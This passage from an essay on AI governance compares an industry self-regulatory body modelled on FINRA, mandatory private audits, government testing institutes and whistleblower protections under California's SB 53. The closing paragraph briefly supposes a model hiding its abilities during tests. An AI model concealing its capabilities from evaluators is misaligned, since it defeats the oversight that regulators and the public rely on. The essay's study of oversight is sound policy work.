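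Thomas's plan would bind all the competitors at once and protect them from antitrust claims when they agree on safety rules. Hassabis's plan would do neither in its voluntary stage, but it would be much easier to start because it does not need Congress to act.

Because there are so few frontier developers, Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members. Officials could watch that many closely, whereas the fraudster Bernard Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. But each member would be rich and politically powerful, and Thomas would give each a seat on the board. If 12 companies held seats, an outside majority like FINRA's would require at least 13 independent directors who understand frontier AI. The argument over METR suggests it would be hard to find 13 people whom everyone accepts.

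The American constitution could also slow such a body down. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in a case brought by Alpine Securities that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private organisation cannot use government power unsupervised. Thomas gives his supervising agency the final say for this reason. An AI body might therefore have to wait for officials to review its decision before shutting down a dangerous developer, so the agency would need experts who could act within hours.

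Kahn identifies a gap in both plans. A rule about models sold in the United States would cover Chinese developers that want American customers, but not a model that a foreign government builds for its own army.

With an industry body of this kind, the public has to trust its independent directors and the agency that oversees them. In return, the public gets rules that apply to every competitor and penalties that do not depend on a company's good will.

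### Private audits required by law

Legislators can also require audits without creating an industry body. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, by a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues that voluntary commitments are a start but that safety will require enforceable standards and independent oversight. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers hire an auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. Illinois's SB 315 will require compliance audits.

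A compliance audit checks whether a company did what its own framework or the law required. If the framework requires the company to test a model for biological risks before release, the auditor can look for the test records and their dates without having to decide whether the tests were hard enough. This makes the audit more reliable but less informative. It works best when the law also specifies what a framework must contain.

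Under such laws, the developer usually picks and pays its auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, shows why this matters. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that the auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59 per cent actually did.

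The researchers and the state regulator then changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so the auditors' income no longer depended on pleasing the factories. They also sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

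An AI law could easily copy the central fund and the random assignment if there were several competent auditors. Repeating the measurements would be harder. Two people measuring smoke from the same chimney should get similar readings, but two good evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Under California's SB 813, which was still pending when Thomas described it in April 2026, a government commission would set standards and license private "independent verification organizations". Developers could choose to be verified by one of these organizations and would receive some protection from lawsuits in return. Thomas objects that a voluntary scheme cannot stop a race between developers, and that the commission would lack companies' knowledge because the bill gives them no direct role in writing the standards.

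The reward is a more serious problem. If a verifier is too lenient, the public gets an unsafe model, and people it harms may find it harder to win compensation. Developers would also have reason to choose the least demanding verifier. The commission could prevent this by withdrawing verifiers' licences, but it would need to know enough to check their work.

AB 1405, another California bill, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. This would only partly answer Desai's question. A public register would let customers see whether an auditor had a history of complaints, but enrolment would not prove that the auditor was competent.

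Mandatory audits move trust to the auditor and whoever supervises her. They still help, because a developer cannot decline the audit and its competitors have to go through the same one.

### Government testers

Governments can also test models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, employs its own researchers to look for dangerous capabilities. Taxpayers fund it, so it does not need developers' money. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model, and it has always said that it is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe.

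In November 2023, several developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only major developer that had given the institute anything like that access. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. The institute relies on invitations from developers, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them, and METR has the same problem.

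The American arrangement is voluntary too. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes Trump's June executive order as a continuation of Biden's approach with more emphasis on national security. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order requests a month of access from developers before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month may be enough to run prepared tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a strange result.

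Government testers also depend on politicians, and a developer can easily outlast an office whose leaders change often. Kahn reports that the director of CAISI resigned in July after about three months, and that the centre had apparently lost influence in a struggle over which agency should lead on AI.

The European Union's AI Office has powers that the British and American testers lack. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The power to fine is a few months old, so it is too early to say how well the office will use its powers.

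In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission comes closest to having such powers, though it does not test models. The law firm Baker Botts expects the commission's investigation of the leading developers to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. That could reveal whether a company misled its customers about safety, but it would happen after the fact and cover only conduct that existing law forbids.

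When governments test models, people have to trust officials to be competent and to use their access only for safety. A government that studies a model's hacking skills may want to use those skills itself. But the public gets testers that the developer did not hire and, in Europe, cannot turn away. The British and European approaches could be combined, with experienced testers examining the models and a regulator making sure they get access.

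### Employees who report problems

An employee is already inside the company, so she can notice a skipped test or a misleading report without anyone's permission. She also knows which documents an investigator should ask for.

Companies can make it expensive for employees to speak out. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and had threatened to take back shares already earned by those who refused. OpenAI then said it would not enforce these terms. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, told the public that the industry was gambling with people's lives, according to Infobae. Resignations like his attract attention, but outsiders can do little with a general warning unless it comes with evidence.

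California already protected employees who report that their employer has broken the law. SB 53 also protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

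These protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor may not qualify, nor may an engineer who maintains the company's computers and notices a danger by chance. The law does not protect people who go to a newspaper.

SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward. The SEC pays them between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than 1 million dollars. A similar reward would do little under SB 53, because the maximum penalty is 1 million dollars per violation. Thirty per cent of that is 300,000 dollars, and a senior researcher may own shares worth many times as much.

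A report also achieves nothing if the person who receives it does not understand it. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, began warning the SEC about Madoff in 2000 and later sent it a long memo explaining why Madoff's returns were impossible. The SEC investigated but missed the fraud, which continued until Madoff confessed in December 2008. Thomas notes that FINRA created an office for whistleblowers after the scandal. Markopolos had needed no protection from an employer, but the investigators did not know enough about trading to follow his evidence. If an employee tells California's Attorney General that a model is hiding its abilities during tests, someone in that office will need to know how to check the claim.
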